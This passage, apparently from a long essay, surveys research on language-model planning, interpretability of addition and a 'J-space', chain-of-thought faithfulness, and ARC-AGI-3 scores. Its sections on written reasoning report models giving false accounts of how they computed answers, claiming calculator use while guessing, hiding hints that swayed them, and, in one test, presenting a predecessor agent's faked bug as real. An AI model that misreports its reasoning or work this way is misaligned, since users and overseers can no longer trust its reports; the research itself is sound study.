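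A small model could follow a strategy for a million moves, so inability to apply a rule is probably not why the larger models failed in Apple's test of the recursive method. But the two experiments differ in several ways. The recursive method requires a solver to remember which larger moves are still unfinished, while a rule like the one about the smallest disk requires only the position and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues' program also kept the context short and settled disagreements by vote. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which suggests that the steps of a bigger puzzle are no harder if the model starts each one afresh.

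Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between *insight*, finding a strategy, and *execution*, carrying it out. People chose the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the experiment tested only execution. In a first attempt to give models some of this work, the researchers had them split large multiplications into smaller ones and vote on how to do it. They call the results promising but leave open whether some important problems can't be split up in this way.

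### The argument from the frontal lobes

McClelland based his hunch about new architecture on the brain's frontal and parietal regions. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) makes a similar argument from brain injuries. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may speak fluently and remember facts but be unable to carry out a plan with several steps. The paper argues that language models have the same problem, and proposes a separate executive system with its own memory to break down goals and choose tools.

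An example from *BeyondBench* (2025) is consistent with this. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts the puzzle with seven disks. It makes 22 correct moves, then illegally puts disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continues for another 40 moves without acknowledging the error, and its final answer is that all the disks are on the last peg. It has made 63 moves, the minimum for six disks, but seven disks take at least 127, so it could have caught the mistake by counting.

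But the comparison with patients supports a weaker conclusion than *Beyond Scaling* draws. It shows that in people, whose brains have separate regions for knowledge and control, one can be impaired without the other, but it doesn't show that a network without such regions can't learn control. The patients lost an ability they once had, while a model that plans badly may have had too little practice at planning.

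Research on human planning also suggests that control involves more than avoiding mistakes. The review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as a search through a tree of possible actions. With K options at each of N steps, the tree has K^N paths. The Tower of Hanoi allows up to three legal moves at a time, so looking ten moves ahead could mean comparing as many as 59,049 paths. People cope by dropping unpromising branches early, looking only a few steps ahead and dividing the task into smaller ones. A system with good cognitive control would have to make such choices too.

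### A planner in six parts

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built the planner in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* on the assumption that language models have most of the skills needed for planning but don't coordinate them. Momennejad and others had earlier found that models planning a route through a building often went between rooms with no door between them, although the same models correctly called such a step impossible when asked about it separately.

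The planner divides the work among six parts, each a separate call to GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three examples. Mondal and colleagues compare most of the parts with regions of the brain.

| Part | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Proposes a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes possible moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules, and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
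| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the subgoal or goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

All these regions are in the frontal lobe, so the parietal regions in McClelland's proposal have no counterpart in the planner.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the task decomposer first proposes one intermediate position as a subgoal. The actor then suggests two moves, and the monitor sends back any that are illegal. The predictor works out the position after each move, and the planner repeats the process from there, which gives four possible positions two moves ahead. The evaluator estimates how far each is from the subgoal, and the planner makes the first move toward the closest one. This continues until the orchestrator judges that the subgoal, and later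 the final goal, has been reached.

Mondal and colleagues replaced the puzzle's disks with numbers and its pegs with lists, so that GPT-4 could not easily recall a solution, and they varied the starting positions. They also tested the planner on routes through a building, on a benchmark with delivery problems, and on a version of Blocks World that uses misleading names. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 with instructions only, by the best of the other methods they tried, and by the planner.

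| Task | GPT-4 alone | Best other method | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route of four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Deliveries by truck and airplane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Blocks World with misleading names | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The planner did best on most of the tasks, but it still failed most of the four-disk puzzles, which people can solve with a little patience. On a set of questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, it scored 87.7 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for GPT-4 with a chain of thought and 87.0 percent for people.

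The researchers then removed one part at a time. The planner solved 50 percent of the three-disk puzzles without the task decomposer and 32 percent without looking ahead. Removing the monitor lowered the score the most, to 27 percent, and 31 percent of the proposed moves were illegal, compared with none in the full planner. Checking each step had also helped the small Sudoku transformers.

The monitor succeeded, but the planner still made another kind of mistake. In one run it failed on six puzzles, each time making legal moves that brought it no closer to the subgoal. In five of them, it returned to positions it had already reached. A check against the rules can't catch such moves, and neither can a vote if most of the calls produce the same bad move. Two of the failures began with a poor subgoal.

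Supplying the method had done little in Apple's experiment, and describing the recursive strategy to GPT-4 had mixed effects. With the strategy in its prompt, GPT-4 alone improved from 11 to 23 percent. With a chain of thought it improved from 42 to 50 percent, and with only worked examples it stayed at 46 percent. The planner's task decomposer had the same strategy, so the planner's lead came from how it used the strategy.

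The coordination requires many calls. A three-disk puzzle took about 43 on average, although the puzzles that the planner solved needed an average of only 4.4 moves. A fixed program also selected which part to call next. The 2025 journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, repeats that language models struggle to coordinate these functions themselves.

### Built in, learned, or left to a harness

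Apple's comparison of matched models suggests that training can produce some of this coordination. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles than their counterparts without extended thinking, even when both had the same total number of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so the advantage came from training. Rewards had also strengthened checking and backtracking in Countdown.

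Reasoning models also made part of the six-part planner unnecessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the standard five-disk puzzle almost every time in a single response, whereas GPT-4 had usually failed with three disks. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because Claude was given the familiar version of the puzzle and GPT-4 the disguised one. Still, Claude's result makes it hard to argue that a transformer needs separate parts to plan at all.

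Training had not made these models reliable over hundreds of moves. The system that managed a million moves got its reliability from a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls. For a task with known steps, this seems to be the best solution. It can use a small, cheap model, and engineers can calculate the error rate in advance. But somebody has to know the steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues did the hard part of the planning when they wrote the strategy into the prompt. In an unfamiliar task, the model must do that part itself, and the planner's poor subgoals show that it can fail in ways that voting and rule-checking don't fix.

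The proposal to build control into the network itself is the least tested. *Beyond Scaling* gives reasons to try it but reports no comparison in which a network with a separate executive system learns to plan better than an ordinary one. A useful experiment would train both on the same short plans and then test them on longer ones, without outside software to track the state. If only the network with the executive system succeeded, McClelland's hunch about architecture would have much stronger support.

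The result would also depend on what counts as the system. A person with a wooden Tower of Hanoi doesn't have to remember where the disks are, because the pegs show it. In their 1986 account of reasoning, Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues treat such outside aids as a normal part of human thought. By that standard, a model should be allowed to use its harness. But people often decide for themselves to write something down or check a result, while in the million-move run the researchers made those decisions in advance.

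## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Language models can do some sums without tools or a chain of thought. Given 36 + 59, they answer 95 without writing anything that shows how they got there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this sum inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. They then asked the model how it had found the answer, and its explanation did not match what they had traced.

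### Two routes to 95

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's calculations using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, and drew the most important effects as a graph. Because the graph describes the second network, they checked it by changing features in Claude and comparing the effect on the answer with the one expected from the graph.

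For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

The estimate can be rough. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits.

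The feature that pairs 6 with 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorize. The network needs such entries because a single unit can't recognize a sum directly. A unit becomes active if its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a unit should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs have 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers, so the unit's two totals add up to the same amount for each pair. If both sums that make 5 pass the threshold, at least one of the others must too.

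In companion experiments, suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the last digit of 59 gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92, from 6 + 6.

Even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, Claude uses the feature that pairs 6 with 9. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicts 1995 as the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that pairs 9 with 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a fact about last digits that, like a rule, it could apply in very different settings.

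### A correct rule and a false report

Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, and the method works for any two numbers. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same features as before. As far as they could tell, the model had not used the rule it described.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Backpropagation shaped the circuits that add, keeping whatever reduced the model's errors. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the method they were taught. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to match the circuits. Claude therefore had an implicit skill for addition and could state an explicit rule for it, but the rule did not describe how Claude added.

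The model may still be able to carry. The researchers had told it to answer in one word. If it had written the sum out in columns, each digit would have become part of its input, and later steps could have used the carried 1.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many then explain why they chose it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, compare these experiments with Claude's account of addition. They say that genuine introspection in people is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step reasoning. If so, a person couldn't accurately report a process like Claude's single-pass addition either. The Sudoku novices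 who described their strategy after 89 puzzles may also have described it inaccurately, but nobody could observe their reasoning directly to check.

The check on Claude is also limited, because the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, so it could have missed a carrying step. But the suppression experiments show that the two paths matter, so Claude's account is at best seriously incomplete.

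### Looking for rules inside transformers

Claude's addition looks more like a set of useful shortcuts than a general procedure. Other calculations in a transformer might be closer to rules. Griffiths and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine the mechanisms to find out whether networks implement symbolic systems or work so differently that theories of the mind could do without symbols. They expect the answer is somewhere in between.

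Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something fairly close to symbols in language models. They gave the models sequences such as "cup, sky, cup" and "dog, tree, dog", and then "pen, lamp" to complete. The words are unrelated, so a model has to detect that the third word repeats the first.

The researchers traced the answer to three groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions. Heads in the early layers mark each word by its role, so "cup", "dog" and "pen" all count as the first item. Heads in the middle layers determine which role comes next, using the roles rather than the words. Heads in the later layers find the word that currently fills that role, which gives "pen".

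To test this, Yang and colleagues ran a model on sequences with different patterns and copied the output of particular heads from one run into another. The model then answered as if the word had the other role, which is what should happen if those heads carry the role. A mechanism that separates a role from the word that fills it is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must have. It developed without anyone building it in, although the models were trained on vast amounts of text written by people who use symbols. The patterns were very short, so the study doesn't show how much of a longer argument such heads could support.

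### A rule with one case missing

In the preprint *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026), of the company Kortical, asks whether a transformer can work out part of a rule that its training never shows directly. He trained two-layer networks to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. In his main test, which uses the XOR operation, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

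Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the answer to one of them. Suppose the missing pattern is 101, which contains two 1s and should give 0. The patterns that differ from it in only one cell are 001, 111 and 100, and all three give 1. A learner that relies on the most similar examples will therefore answer 1. Gray proves that several standard methods of this kind must get the missing case wrong.

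The network could still learn the answer indirectly. It had to predict four rows in succession, each from its own prediction of the row before. Wherever the hidden pattern occurred, the training program ignored the network's answer, but a wrong answer was still used to predict the next row and could cause errors in predictions that were scored. A separate program confirmed that two successive rows are enough to determine the missing answer, but one row is not.

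Only eight of 80 runs of ordinary length, covering all eight patterns, succeeded. Gray then trained for more than four times as long on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Random guessing would be right half the time, since the hidden value can only be 0 or 1, but the networks' average accuracy on the hidden pattern in the shorter runs was 10.6 percent. They therefore started with a strong tendency to give the wrong answer, and most of them overcame it in the longer runs.

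To test whether the indirect signal was responsible, Gray used a rule that depends on five cells and hid eight of its 32 patterns. All ten runs succeeded when the network passed its predicted probabilities from row to row. Only one run succeeded when the network first rounded each prediction to 0 or 1, which makes it harder to trace an error back to its source. None succeeded when the network predicted a single row.

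Gray also looked inside two of the successful XOR networks. Disabling either layer ruined their performance. The right answer could be read from the network's activity after the second layer but not after the first, which suggests that the first layer collects the neighboring values and the second combines them. His other evidence is weaker. He fitted a formula with a term for every combination of the three cells, and it matched XOR exactly. Such a formula has eight coefficients and can fit any function of three cells, so the match confirms what the network computes but not how.

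In a second task, a network received numbers and had to name the two operations that connected them. It had trained on every operation but never on one particular pair. Gray changed only the numbers that identified one operation. The network gave the new name for that operation in 77 to 100 percent of cases and usually kept the other name. He says his results show that transformers can discover and communicate unseen rules. The network did discover rules on this small scale, but "communicate" is too strong, because it only combined names it had learned to write for operations it already knew.

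Gray's experiments show that a transformer can fill a gap in a rule by finding the value that makes everything else consistent. He acknowledges that they don't show how often large language models learn this way. His tiny networks had perfect data and a rule that never changed. Goodale and Mascarenhas got a different result when they left "repeat four times" out of a network's training, but that network had no later errors to help it infer what was missing.

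### What a model can put into words

Claude's account of how it added was wrong, but it may be able to report other parts of its processing correctly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such parts in newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers measured how slightly changing the model's activity (the numbers it holds at each position and layer) would affect how likely it was to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to separate activity that makes a word like "spider" more likely in general from activity that leads to it only in one context. The averages gave a pattern of numbers for each word at each layer. By comparing the model's activity with these patterns, the researchers could list the words it was most ready to produce,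 including words it never wrote. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for the table of effects, and they call the part of the activity it picks out the *J-space*.

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

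The pattern for "ant" might have worked because it already contained a trace of "six". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers, so the model apparently used the animal to find the number. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed a similar order, with 21 first, then 42, then 49. The lens shows the result of each step but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21.

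Two further experiments distinguish what a model can do from what it can report. In the first, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so its ability to write the language did not depend on the part of its activity it used to name the language.

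In the second experiment, a model continued a text with evenly broken lines, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the same information in both cases, but the question led it to put that information in a form it could report. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that implicit skill and reportable knowledge can differ within a single network.

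Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest J-space patterns throughout the middle of the network, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell nearly to zero. Its performance on math word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written steps seem to hold some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally, as marks on paper do for people in the 1986 account of human reasoning.

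### From stating a principle to acting on it

In one experiment that bears directly on teaching, the group interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with principles of good conduct suited to the situation. They trained it only on these reflections, not on what to do in the tasks.

They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and faked one. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" now appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Suppressing the patterns for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22.

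In the codebook experiments, a transformer could recite definitions that it could not use. Here, learning to state principles changed a model's behavior, even without practice in acting on them. The principles would have appeared many times in the model's original training data, so learning to state them may have led it to use knowledge it already had rather than teaching it anything new. Still, the result supports McClelland's view that putting a principle into words can help a learner act on it.

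### What the J-space leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues named their "global workspace" after a theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain's many specialized processes work separately, and a person becomes aware of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and colleagues include two of the theory's main proponents, who locate the human workspace largely in the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex. McClelland had two of these regions in mind when he guessed that networks would need new components. A standard transformer seems to have developed part of the workspace's function without being given a separate component for it. But keeping "spider" available for the next step is a much more limited ability than cognitive control of a long plan.

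The lens finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single word or piece of a word, so it would miss any part of the workspace that isn't verbal. It also lists words without showing how they fit together. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, but not the rule that spiders have eight legs. In a broader test, where the same swap had to work across questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, and swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, which would fit its false account of addition, or its way of representing them may not match the lens. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space gives models only limited access to their own processing, but say that the evidence is not yet sufficient.

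The researchers take no position on whether a model with a workspace has experiences. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Claude. In the commentary, he says he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a space of this kind, but he does not accept every detail of the account. He expects the lens to miss some things and to produce false alarms.

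### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can describe a calculation wrongly, as Claude's account of carrying did. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes two more cases from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one case, the researchers gave the model a hard calculation, suggested a wrong answer and asked it to check the result. The model wrote out reasoning that supported the suggestion, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. In the other case, the researchers suggested no answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

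In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often such omissions happen. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Training one model further with reinforcement learning for correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon leveled off.

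Those rates apply to two models from early 2025 and to one kind of influence. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, so it has little need to mention it. But when a calculation has too many steps for a single pass, the model has to write some of them down to get the answer. The math problems in the J-space experiment fit this distinction, since written steps made up for much of what the researchers had suppressed. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to the intermediate results a model needs than to the reasons it prefers one answer. Even a calculation can contain written steps that make no difference, though, as the experiments that altered written subgoals show.

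### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

A network without language can't describe what it knows, even inaccurately. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person but can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to people.

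The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along its preferred line of play with its activity along weaker lines it had considered. They treated any pattern that consistently separated the two as a candidate chess concept, then discarded candidates that human games already captured well. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this training helped the weaker network find AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind.

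In the human study, four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions without help, then studied positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first, though some improved much more than others. With only four players and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from general practice with AlphaZero's style of play. The results still suggest that even players at this level can learn from patterns found inside a network.

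The skill came from AlphaZero, but the researchers did most of the teaching. They decided what was worth teaching, chose the examples and checked that a weaker learner could benefit. They taught each concept through positions and moves, without first putting it into a general statement. The players may have formed such statements themselves, but the researchers did not test whether they could pass the concepts on to others.

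## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In the experiments described so far, people told the system what counted as success, and often the rules as well. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, leaves the player to discover the goal, the rules and what the buttons do. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The foundation's earlier tests gave a solver a few pairs of colored grids and asked it to work out how one turned into the other, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player can learn how a game works only by taking actions in it.

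The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A language model receives the grid as text and is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

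Anyone can play 25 of the games. The official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. It keeps another 55 for a competition.

### A bucket and some paint

The public game cd82 contains a bucket, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. The player gets no explanation of any of this and might begin by trying the keys. They would learn that the third key turns the bucket and the fifth applies paint, but they would still have to work out the goal.

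The player could reasonably guess that the bucket's direction determines which side gets the paint, and test this by turning the bucket and painting again. If the paint lands on a different side, the result is consistent with the guess. The pattern in the corner then suggests that the goal is to keep turning and painting until the result matches the pattern. If the level then ends, the player has good evidence that both guesses were right.

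Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 solved every level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved no levels, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus identified the turning mechanic by its fourth move and the paint mechanic by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan for copying the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or Flood-It, an existing color puzzle.

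### What the score counts

For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A model that uses fewer actions than the person can earn up to 115 percent. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

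Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29 percent. At half the human pace, it would score 7 percent.

A model can therefore make some progress and still score close to zero. Opus 4.7 completed the first of seven levels in the game ka59 in 37 actions and scored 2.04 percent for the game. A perfect first level would have earned 3.6 percent. ARC Prize also stops a model that uses five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so a slow learner may never finish.

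The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people completed each game, out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people completed the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished bp35, the hardest for people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that too few people could solve, so the 100 percent figure reflects how the games were selected and is a poor measure of how a typical person would do.

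The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Matching the baseline on every level is therefore much harder than matching an average player. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's score (percent) |
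|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

Karten noted in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score was still 1.5 percent on June 30, so most of the rise came after that. Scores higher than Astra's have since been reported, but only by people who built their own harnesses. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95 percent for Opus 5 with files and basic tools. That score is presumably for the public games, since outsiders can't access the others.

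ARC Prize's analysis of 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 helps explain the low scores in the spring. In the most common failure, as in cd82, a model correctly saw what a key did but didn't work out how that served a goal. Models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and then wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game.

A third failure was to complete a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 acted on the false rule that a click teleported its character. It still won the first level, which allowed for the mistake, and the win seemed to confirm the rule. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

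The two models also made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but seldom committed to any of them. (GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode because the scored runs didn't show it.) Opus 4.8 treated the screen as a set of interacting objects and completed some early levels, but ARC Prize (2026) found that it still committed to a wrong subgoal.

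ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, the model translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections without being asked.

Astra developed its own shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a plan from one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its color. At maximum reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models that worked out a game's mechanics generally needed about as many actions as people, although ARC Prize had expected even models that could solve the games to need much more exploration. ARC Prize hasn't published a comparable count of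 Astra's mistakes, but its score of 99.9 percent suggests that it rarely pursued wrong goals or forgot rules.

### What each harness supplies

Astra scored 37 points lower on the Standard harness than on the Provider Adapter harness. Both give the model the same games and actions, but they differ in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations into summaries, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

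Two months earlier, OpenAI had investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and described the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within the limit. Some levels take people 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

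This casts some doubt on the analysis of the spring failures. In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 recognized mirrored movement by step 4 and completed the first level. By step 227 it had discovered that the mirror line could move, but it then began inventing rules about punching holes. If its harness worked as OpenAI describes, the model could no longer see the first level by then. But lost memory can't explain mistakes within the first few moves, such as failing to see what the bucket was for.

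For Astra, ARC Prize published scores at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (percent) | Provider Adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so compaction may account for much of that difference. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. It also runs each setting only once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little.

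The model's weights were the same on both harnesses, so Astra can evidently discover the rules of these games. On the Standard harness, it lacked access to its earlier findings. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

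Still, the Standard harness allows notes, so a solver that knew what it would need later could write it down. The notes have to explain the game to a reader who no longer has the reasoning behind them, which is similar to testing whether a learner can pass on a rule. Astra's notes were precise, but most of ARC Prize's examples record positions, controls and planned moves, with few reasons. Deciding what to write down is part of cognitive control, and Astra did much worse when it relied on notes than it could with better memory. ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage with notes alone.

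The adapter's advantage doesn't seem to come from human knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built an earlier harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of another game but stayed at 0 on bp35. Noqta reports that Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Retaining the model's reasoning and summarizing the conversation are both settings of that kind. Within a single game, they serve roughly the same purpose as the codebook network's episodic memory, except that the model writes its own summaries and no researcher picks out the relevant episodes.

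The grids may also have been an obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, averaged 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. The paper treats this as a rough estimate of how much of the difficulty is spatial. Short strings also take up much less of a model's context than grids, so the result fits the memory explanation equally well.

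### Players in a brain scanner

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models by counting their moves. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also compared models with people's brain activity, using an older collection of simple grid games whose rules the player must discover. The data came from 32 adults, who each learned six games in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as an indirect sign of activity. Each game had nine levels, and people had a minute for each level. Objects appeared as colored squares, so players couldn't recognize a key or a door by sight.

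Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games in text. They received the colors and positions of objects, along with general hints about how grid games work. The number of moves they needed for a first win on a level was close to the human range, whereas networks trained from scratch on each game by reinforcement learning needed vastly more. But the models won only 11 to 65 percent of their levels, compared with 75 percent for people. The conditions also differed, because people moved on after a minute, while a model had to win twice in a row to advance.

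People also improved more than the models after a first win. Their later wins on a level took a median of 32 moves, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their entire winning route, including a useless trip to a locked door before fetching the key, even though their written reasoning had identified the shorter route. Larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models hardly ever did it.

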